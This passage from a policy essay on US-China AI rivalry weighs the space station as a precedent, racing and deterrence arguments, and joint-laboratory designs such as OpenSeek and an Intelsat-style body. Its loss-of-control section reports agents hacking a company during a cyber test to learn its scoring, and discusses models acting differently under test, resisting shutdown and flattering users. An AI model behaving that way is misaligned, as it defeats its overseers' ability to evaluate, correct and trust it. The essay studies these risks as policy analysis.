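The station is currently due to run until 2030. Russia had previously committed only to 2028. *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that Bakanov announced the longer term in July 2026, just after a Soyuz had delivered two Russians and an American. One of the Russians, Pyotr Dubrov, had been on board during the anti-satellite test. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, was at the launch site and said the talks had also touched on common technical standards for the two countries' future stations. At the time, air leaks on the ageing station were straining relations between the agencies.

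In September Bakanov told Russia's prime minister that the Americans had asked for the two extra years and that Russia had agreed. *МКС пока рано на пенсию* (2026) reports that he said in October the station would come down in 2031 or 2032. That same month Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, told the upper house of the Russian parliament that the partners were discussing operations until 2032, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *International Space Station operations may be extended until 2032*. The partners have not agreed to that date, and the news of the talks comes from the Russian side.

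Russia also plans a station of its own. It expects to launch the first module in 2028 and to spend nearly 610 billion roubles (about $6.35 billion), according to Infobae's *Rusia aprueba extender la explotación de su segmento en la EEI* (2026). A former head of Roscosmos said the station would be open to foreign modules, but after three decades of partnership, neither Russia nor the United States has committed to building another station with the other.

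### The rival left outside

American law makes it very hard for NASA to work with China. Chinese officials said in 2007 that they hoped to take part in the station. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman worried about espionage and human rights, added a clause to a spending law forbidding NASA to spend money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorised it. Congress has kept renewing this clause, known as the Wolf Amendment. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology.

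China built its own station instead, launching the core of Tiangong in April 2021 and finishing the basic structure in late 2022. The amendment cannot have been the original cause, since China had been planning a station since 1992. Russia's place in the partnership also did not stop it from helping China. One specialist at the 2000 workshop said China's Shenzhou spacecraft was clearly an upgrade of the Soyuz, and thought the United States had been slow to notice how much technology was moving between Russia and China.

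The United States and Russia were partners in the station and China was not, which allows a rough comparison. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, the United States did the same in 2008, and Russia did in 2021. Membership made no obvious difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that a shared project restrains military behaviour. But three countries are too few to prove much, and Russia might have behaved worse if its partners had shut it out.

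### Why the station lasted

The case that cooperation eased the rivalry is strongest for a small group of engineers who had once worked in secret for the Soviet military. They got to know their American counterparts, and some of their companies came to have more to lose from a forbidden sale. One of the specialists in 2000 thought that good relations in space helped limit the damage when relations failed elsewhere. That may have been true, and we can't know how 2014 or 2022 would have gone without the station. But nobody has pointed to a war, a deployment or a weapons programme that either government gave up for the sake of the station.

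The timing fits better with the view that tensions eased first and made cooperation possible. In 1991 the Soviet Union proposed docking the American shuttle with its Mir station, and the United States refused, reportedly because several departments feared it would endanger technology and national security. By June 1992 the Soviet Union was gone, and the American and Russian presidents approved a very similar plan. The technology was no less sensitive than it had been a year earlier, but the United States no longer regarded Russia as an enemy.

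However, the early improvement in relations between the United States and Russia does not explain why the station survived when relations later worsened. Its small military value must have helped, because a government can share a laboratory for growing crystals with an enemy without making that enemy noticeably stronger. After Russia annexed Crimea, Congress restricted the use of Russian engines on rockets carrying American military satellites, but it left the station alone.

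But having little military value was not enough to save other joint projects. The European Space Agency suspended its Mars rover mission with Russia in March 2022, six months before the planned launch, although a Mars rover has even less military value than a space station. The 1977 plan also collapsed. In both cases, the partners could stop before they had anything flying together. By 2022, the station was a single working spacecraft with a crew aboard, and neither side could easily have run it alone.

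The most plausible explanation is that the partners started during a thaw in relations, built something that threatened neither of them, and later found it very awkward to leave. A joint AI laboratory would have to start without such a thaw, and what it built could change the military balance.

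## How dangerous is military competition over AI?

Competition over AI could start a war between the United States and China, or produce an AI that nobody can control. The likelihood of each depends on what the two countries are competing for. Both are bringing AI into their armed forces, which makes any crisis between them somewhat more dangerous. A race to build superintelligence would be much more dangerous, but it is far from clear that China is trying to win such a race.

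### Attacking whoever is ahead

A country that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming lead has a reason to attack before the rival gets it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) begin their case against racing in *The Manhattan Trap* with this kind of preventive attack. They assume, without trying to prove it, that the first country to build superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, as people who want the United States to race believe. They then ask what a rival who believed this would do.

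Nuclear powers deter attack because they could retaliate. A decisive advantage over one of them would have to include a way to prevent retaliation, such as finding and destroying all its missile submarines. If China's leaders believed that an American AI project was about to provide this, their last chance to act would be before the project succeeded. They might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the United States would not start a nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman point out that having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because it would seem less risky.

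They see only three ways for a country to race without provoking this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might keep the project secret, but that would be hard because rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or the rivals might think they could win, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Espionage creates a further dilemma. If China can steal the model weights, the United States loses the lead it raced for, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

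Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who had fallen behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence, since the players didn't face the consequences of a real war. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) also expects that China and Russia would probably strike first to stop the United States from becoming permanently dominant. He is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

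Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. AI tipping an existing crisis over Taiwan into war is easier to imagine than a surprise attack on a data centre in Texas.

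### Would nuclear deterrence still work?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could provide a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. As the editors summarise his argument, an attacker would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in an extremely complex operation that it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Building a perfect missile shield would be difficult for the same reasons. Even a country that AI had made far richer and stronger could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

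If Fearon is right, there is much less reason to race or to attack whoever is ahead. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or turn a society against itself.

Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence partly because it is hard to imagine. They argue that viruses were also hard to imagine before modern medicine, and biological warfare is now a real risk. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives little reason to think that an AI could find every submarine. Fearon's countermeasures are specific, and any leader who ordered a first strike would be risking whole cities on an untried plan.

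Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe, so Fearon's argument will calm a crisis only if they find it convincing. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller stresses that a government could attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Chinese strategists put great weight on mutual vulnerability, according to Katzke and Futerman, so they might take even a small threat to it seriously.

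### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments could use the threat of attack to keep the peace. A power has little reason to start an AI project that could give it dominance if it knows that its rivals will sabotage the project. Sabotage could begin with hacking and go as far as strikes on data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

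Critics soon replied, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set out changes that the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is knowing when to carry out the threat. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run might produce a better coding assistant or the beginnings of superintelligence. A government would need to find the project, judge correctly how close it was to being dangerous and still have the means to stop it. It could act too late for the threat to work, or so early that it started a war over an ordinary commercial product.

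Mutual sabotage also needs data centres to stay vulnerable, and governments will probably try to protect them. Mueller suggests that a government can avert attacks on AGI projects by hiding and hardening its facilities, threatening to retaliate, or offering rewards for restraint, such as openness or shared technology. Hiding and hardening would undo mutual sabotage, because a rival could no longer count on its attack working. Retaliation is also difficult, since a victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination. A joint laboratory would count as a reward if it removed the reasons to race.

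RAND has since described a harsher version (summarised by Clark, 2026, in *Import AI 473*). The United States would halt its own frontier development above certain thresholds and prevent foreign programmes from continuing, destroying them if necessary. This is only one of RAND's seven strategies, and RAND advises spending money now to keep several of them open. The one-sided version would make the trigger clearer than it is under mutual sabotage, but China would have to accept American enforcement.

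### Misjudging the balance of power

Governments can count missiles and aircraft and usually have some idea what these can do, but AI is much harder to assess. Rendall and colleagues note that tests of AI capabilities are often imprecise and wrong, so two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who was stronger. Each might then enter a war expecting to win. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, because a country might go into a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had compromised its systems.

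The political scientist Sarah Kreps starts from the same problem but argues that moving faster could make the world safer. She draws on the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself frighten another into responding. Uncertainty intensifies the dilemma because governments that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

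Kreps therefore thinks the dangerous time is the murky period before AGI arrives. Getting through it quickly, with rivals able to follow each other's progress, would leave less time for mistakes. She also thinks AGI could help leaders foresee how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade. Governments and companies would build their own simulation systems but agree on how to test them and present the results, so that even rivals could start from similar forecasts.

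Her argument depends on moderate openness. Governments would need to see information such as test results and the size of training runs, but not the design of each model. She suggests that they could track compute, audit hardware and look for large projects by their energy use. But she acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret could be at a disadvantage, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

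This is a serious weakness, because a race gives both sides more to hide. The editors of the RAND collection ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely, even after AGI arrives. Kreps may be right that a fast, open transition would be safer than a slow, secret one. But acceleration alone would not make the transition open, and a fast, secret transition could be worst of all. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it comes sooner, as many people expect, there will be less time to set up the openness her argument depends on.

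### Less time in a crisis

AI can make a crisis more dangerous without being superintelligent. Armed forces want it partly because it can process intelligence and choose targets faster than people can. If both sides use it, commanders have less time to find out whether an apparent attack is real.

Qi Haotian of Peking University describes how the danger grows with the level of command. His essay is part of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In a single weapon or unit, AI mainly improves speed and precision, and the damage from an error is relatively limited. When commanders use it to combine intelligence and direct forces across a region, an isolated incident could become a wider battle before anyone contained it. At the level of national strategy, better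 reconnaissance could threaten a country's ability to retaliate. A government that expected to lose its nuclear weapons in a first strike might feel pressure to use them early.

The most alarming possibility is that a government would let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and that automation might appeal most to a weaker state that was losing ground. Several governments, including China and the United States in a 2024 joint statement, have promised to keep people in control. Qi thinks the harder problem is that AI could be present at many points in the systems that collect warnings, sort them and recommend a response. A president could then make the final decision personally and still rely on a faulty program.

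Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that machines might sometimes decide better than frightened people. But they also cite Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and strategy and thinks an AI programmed to assume a rational opponent might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy could also deceive the AI, since even leading models remain vulnerable to manipulation.

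Even without automated weapons, false information could give leaders less time to decide. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University notes that someone can make a realistic fake video in minutes, while experts may need days or weeks to prove it is fake. A government facing public anger can seldom wait that long. In 1962, a crucial message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode, and both governments saw the delay as a serious risk. They later set up a hotline, which sped up communication. With AI, leaders could receive information instantly but have no time to check whether it is true.

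### Losing control

A country could win an AI race and still suffer a disaster, because developers do not yet know how to make sure that an AI pursues the goals they intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, and the differences may appear only after release. Models can also often recognise tests, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so even without hating anyone, a superintelligent AI might take things that people need and resist attempts to switch it off.

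Existing AI systems already break rules to get a reward. Rendall and colleagues cite a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test of the agents' cyber skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents apparently did this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

This is a long way from a superintelligence escaping human control, and experts disagree about how likely such an escape is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though this included systems well short of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability, but they argue that people who favour racing should worry more than most, because an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it. Building such an AI before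 rivals could catch up would probably require extremely rapid improvement, which would leave very little time to develop new methods of control.

Racing would make this worse by taking people, money and time away from safety work. Miles Brundage thinks commercial competition is already having this effect. In the RAND collection, he reports that leading companies now typically allow a few days to a few weeks for outside testing of a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. Better procedures could explain some of the change. But companies still released models with faults they could have found, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

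This evidence is about companies competing for customers. Governments might be more careful with a weapon, or less careful if they thought the country's survival was at stake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials could accept a more than 10% risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has already used the danger of losing ground to competitors as an argument against regulating AI.

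### How much safety would competitors give up?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

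μ sets how much capability matters compared with safety. When μ is large, teams tend to be far apart, and cutting a few precautions rarely changes who wins. When μ is small, a team can overtake its rivals by taking slightly more risk. The other important number is enmity, e. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it can expect to gain ε × s × e/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. That costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

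s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the results when μ is 1.

| Number of teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

These percentages show that more competitors and more hostility both reduce safety, but they are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of μ and e. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects.

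The most surprising result is that the risk is always lowest when no team knows anyone's capability. If two teams with μ and e both equal to 1 can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because the leading team knows exactly how cautious it can be without tempting the other to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, it would choose a safety level of only 0.3. Teams that know only their own capability take more risks if they are weak.

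This is in tension with Kreps's case for openness, although she is concerned with a different danger. Accurate information about a rival might prevent a war that neither side wanted, but it might also show a nervous leading team that it has no time for more tests. The effect depends on how hostile the teams are. When enmity and μ are both low, telling every team about all the others can be safer than letting each know only about itself.

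The model also lends some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should try to stay well ahead so that it could slow down when necessary to get safety right. In the version where teams know each other's capabilities, a bigger lead produces a safer winner. But the model rules out an attack by the losing side and assumes that the leader values safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington could count on China to stay peaceful, or that the Trump administration cares much about alignment. Katzke and Futerman add that even a safe American superintelligence could give the few people who controlled it enough power to overthrow democracy at home.

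### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a good deal. All the teams are equally hostile to one another, and the model doesn't show how the competition unfolds, only the final result. Teams either know a capability exactly or not at all. There are no inspections or espionage, and safety research never advances while the teams wait. The model also assumes that the first AI will be transformative, so a team gains much less by coming second.

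Later models fill some of these gaps. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that compete over many rounds. If other people find out that a team has ignored safety, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing, so teams have a selfish reason to be careful. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

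*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. They race when the danger is low. Greater danger, faster safety research and more concern for the future make them more willing to hold back, though even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. Racing can be reasonable if the danger really is low, but a company that underestimates the danger could race when it should have stopped.

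People in experiments don't always behave as simple models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. The planned comparison between risk levels did not come out as expected, and participants' own attitudes to risk didn't explain their choices either. How the game began, what the opponent did and the fear of falling behind seemed to matter more. The participants were not making decisions for countries, but the result suggests that warning competitors about the danger may not be enough to make them careful.

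The danger also depends on whether governments would prefer to hold back together. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but rejects that case. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is so dangerous that governments face a trust dilemma instead. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that expects the other to hold back therefore does best by holding back too.

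Fear can still push such a country into racing. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead, accepting a 10% chance of human extinction because it doesn't trust China to wait.

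### Are the United States and China racing?

China and the United States are competing over military AI. Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of China's armed forces, which he wants to be broadly modern by 2035 and world-class by mid-century. Qi writes that the United States is also speeding up its use of AI, to preserve its advantages on future battlefields. In his view, both countries are investing heavily and neither is willing to look weak. He gives no spending figures, so his account doesn't show which country is investing more.

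Both governments have also adopted some restraints. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. China has called on all countries to keep military AI safe and under human control, and says it does not want an arms race. Qi sees the two positions as broadly compatible, but the American directive assigns duties to particular officials, while the Chinese documents he cites mostly set out principles for all countries. The Tsinghua centre that published his essay also does research for Chinese ministries, which is a reason for some caution about the essay's account of Beijing's intentions.

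An army can use AI to sort satellite pictures, repair aircraft or guide drones without trying to build superintelligence, so none of this means that either country is racing to build it. Using AI in these ways increases the dangers of misjudgement and haste, but the arguments about a decisive advantage, and most of those about losing control, apply to a race to superintelligence.

Talk of such a race is common in the United States. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration published an AI action plan called *Winning the Race* in July 2025. That November, an executive order brought frontier models into government research on energy, materials and the life sciences. Clark, who has an interest in the matter as a co-founder of Anthropic, describes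 American strategy as mostly acceleration, with almost nothing spent on brakes.

But American policy has not been consistent. The administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world. The United States also still relies heavily on a few large companies to build AI. Those companies are competing hard, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up.

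The evidence mostly suggests that China is not racing to build superintelligence. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, another contributor to the Tsinghua report, writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. They focus on spreading AI through industry and government and on building the computing networks to support it. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports similar comments from an unnamed expert at a leading Chinese university. The expert said that large Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, but that the idea is not driving Communist Party policy and most companies care more about robots and other products they can sell soon.

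Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States have almost entirely created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which can benefit from looser regulation if politicians believe the story.

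Some evidence points the other way. Brakel noted in 2024 that the computer scientist Zhu Songchun was directing a state-backed programme to develop AGI. *The Economist* had identified Zhu and the science minister, Yin Hejun, as leading opponents of restraint. Other prominent Chinese scientists were warning about the dangers, and Brakel thought they were winning the argument. By October 2025, NBC News reported that China had begun to talk about superintelligence.

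Public documents and conversations with scholars can't rule out a secret Chinese programme. But its energy use and supply chains would make it hard to hide, as they would for an American one. The evidence suggests that China wants very capable AI and has companies trying to build AGI, but that its government has not made reaching superintelligence first a national priority.

That could change quickly, partly because of what the United States does. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that it is already racing spreads. An American crash programme to stay ahead of China could then give China its best reason to start its own.

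## What would a joint AI laboratory look like?

The most detailed designs for a joint AI laboratory differ on whether China should belong, who should have the final say and whether anyone else may build frontier models. One would make the United States and China equal owners, and another would give the United States 52% of the votes. A third would outlaw advanced AI development everywhere else. A European plan is mostly about catching up with American companies.

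Brundage points out that projects called "CERN for AI" could still differ in how far they replace private AI development, the order of their steps, and how they make money from their inventions.

### An equal partnership between Washington and Beijing

Goldstein and Salib first explain why the United States and China are unlikely to agree to stop developing frontier AI. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on houses or schools, but one that gave up frontier AI would lose new medicines, scientific discoveries and a great deal of wealth along with the weapons. However, because models are so cheap to copy, the leading country could always share its best one, and then no country would gain a decisive lead.

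The leader might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose the joint laboratory as a solution to this problem, since neither owner would have to trust the other to hand over its best model. This works only as long as the laboratory stays ahead of everyone else, including any secret project by one of its owners.

Goldstein and Salib propose creating the laboratory by merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into something like "OpenSeek". It would hire the best researchers from both countries, and the two governments would direct their AI spending to it until it had more compute than anyone else. Researchers at rival companies in Silicon Valley are known for swapping ideas at parties, which is a problem for their employers. Goldstein and Salib think such leaks would help in a joint laboratory, because the two countries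 would be learning the same things at the same time.

The laboratory would train one base model, then fine-tune it into an American version and a Chinese version. Fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts how a model behaves without retraining it from scratch. Each version would suit its country's politics and values, so the two might answer a question about Taiwan differently while being equally good at chemistry.

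The two countries would also split the compute for running the models roughly equally. Having the same model would mean little if one country could run 10,000 copies for every one the other could. The split may be the hardest part for the United States to accept, since it still puts conditions on the sale of advanced chips to China. Goldstein and Salib don't explain whether the split covers only the laboratory's chips or every data centre in the two countries. If it covers only the laboratory's chips, a country with more private data centres might still run many more copies.

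They also give no voting rule, which matters a lot when there are two equal owners. Suppose a safety test suggests that a half-trained model is deceiving its developers. The Americans want to stop training, but the Chinese think the test is faulty. If the laboratory needs both governments' consent to continue, either can halt it at any time, perhaps to help a project of its own. If it needs both governments' consent to stop, the less cautious one decides how much risk they both take. Requiring consent to continue would probably be safer, but either government could then easily paralyse the laboratory.

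The space station's partners avoid some deadlocks by letting NASA's chair settle practical questions when time runs out. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a chair from the other country with a casting vote. The station also required far less sharing, because the United States and Russia connected modules that each still owned, whereas OpenSeek would combine the two countries' staff, research and intellectual property. The station also included Europe, Japan and Canada, while Goldstein and Salib give no terms for countries other than the United States and China.

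### How Intelsat worked

The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, would put the United States in charge instead. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. An earlier Forethought paper by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), describes how Intelsat worked.

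In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested landing on the Moon and building a global satellite system, since the United States already led in satellites. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellites, but most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. Kennedy's officials also wanted to reach developing countries, partly to keep them from becoming communist.

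In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other countries. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement that created Intelsat. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. They received a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

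A member's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls also counted, which helped the United States because it had calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over at least some of the Europeans. But on some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the support of those three countries was then enough. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

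The United States got these terms quickly because it negotiated with a small group and put off the hardest arguments. It kept the talks out of the United Nations, where the Soviet Union might have caused delays and developing countries would probably have wanted one vote per country. It promised to renegotiate later in exchange for control at the start. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, by which time it had many competitors.

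MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat should be considered alongside the two usual precedents, CERN and the Manhattan Project. They expect people to use AGI mainly for commerce, whereas CERN does science and the Manhattan Project built a weapon. Satellites were both commercially valuable and strategically important, and Intelsat gave America's allies some real influence without requiring the United States to give up control. In 2025 they did not claim that Intelsat was clearly a better model than the others, but by January 2026 MacAskill was calling it his preferred one.

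Forethought acknowledges important differences between Intelsat and a joint AI laboratory. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for secret communications, so Intelsat's members were not sharing their most sensitive technology. Even so, American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from the military systems. Separating the civilian and military uses of a frontier model would be much harder.

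Intelsat's history is also more encouraging about cooperation with allies than with rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. This mattered little because most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic and Intersputnik remained tiny. China already has strong AI companies and would have much more reason than the Soviet Union did to build a serious rival to an American-led AGI project.

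### Who would own Intelsat for AGI?

MacAskill would begin with nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential, but he leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later. He would invite Taiwan and China as ordinary members, along with other countries and any company worth more than $1 trillion.

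The organisation would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise attempt. The companies would first build AGI and eventually superintelligence. MacAskill uses a demanding definition of AGI, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. He hopes a large lead would let the developers slow down at dangerous moments. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but splitting up the model weights and building in off-switches would make it harder for the US government to seize the whole project.

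The United States might accept limits on its power in return for allied money, researchers and a more secure supply of chips. If the allies negotiated as a bloc, they could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or close their markets to American AI. They had no such leverage over Intelsat. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, then realised they didn't have the technology.

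Forethought presents all this as unfinished work, and MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong. He thinks the United States would be more likely to agree if its leaders expected AI to start improving itself explosively fast. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as just another technology like electricity or the internet, in which case sharing the cost would be a larger part of the appeal.

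### Can the United States be outvoted?

The United States would own 52% of the organisation, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the rules, whether or not they join, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be allocated by ownership share, except that companies and individuals would get none.

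Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting the goals and values the company may give the AI, and deciding when to release a model or its weights. The United States can block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48%, but it can't pass one alone. If all the other founders support it, together they have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed.

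Suppose the other eight own equal shares of about 1.9% each. The United States and five of them would meet the founders' condition, but they would have only 61.4% of the votes and would need another 5.3% from elsewhere. Any four of the eight could block a major decision by refusing to agree, even though they would own only 7.5% between them. For example, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could stop the release of a model against the wishes of the United States. This gives the allies considerably more influence than they would have from their 15% share of the votes alone.

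However, the result depends on which shares count towards the total. MacAskill doesn't specify whether the total includes shares owned by companies or unsold shares. The table shows how much this could change the result.

| Shares that carry votes | Total | US share of votes | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52% | No |
| Founders' 67, the reserved 10, and 10 that other countries buy | 87 | 59.8% | No |
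| Founders' 67 and the reserved 10 | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders' 67 only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares didn't count, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the founders' condition would restrain it. MacAskill includes that condition in his main proposal, but his draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so if governments signed the draft as written, the United States could in that situation rewrite it alone.

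This is probably an oversight, and negotiators could fix it by restoring the founders' condition or counting every share in the total. But a single clause could determine whether the plan achieves one of MacAskill's main aims, which is to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence.

Like Intelsat's first agreement, this one would be temporary. Members would settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' bargaining position. AGI might instead make the American lead much larger, in which case the allies would be renegotiating when the United States needed them least.

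### What MacAskill offers countries outside

Members would need permission to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, about 50 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The organisation could change this limit as the technology advanced. It could approve larger training runs, with oversight to make sure the resulting models couldn't do much to automate AI research.

A country that stayed out would be "in good standing" if it verifiably respected the limit and didn't attack members. It would receive a share of the profits, restricted use of the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It could also trade in AI products. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

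Forethought would divide half of the reserved 10% equally among countries and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, China would get roughly 0.9%. It could join and buy more, but even with the whole 23% it couldn't block a decision that all the founders supported, assuming every share counted. This is little to offer China in return for giving up its own frontier models. If China thought it could build AGI alone, the threat of losing AI-related trade might only persuade it to become more self-sufficient.

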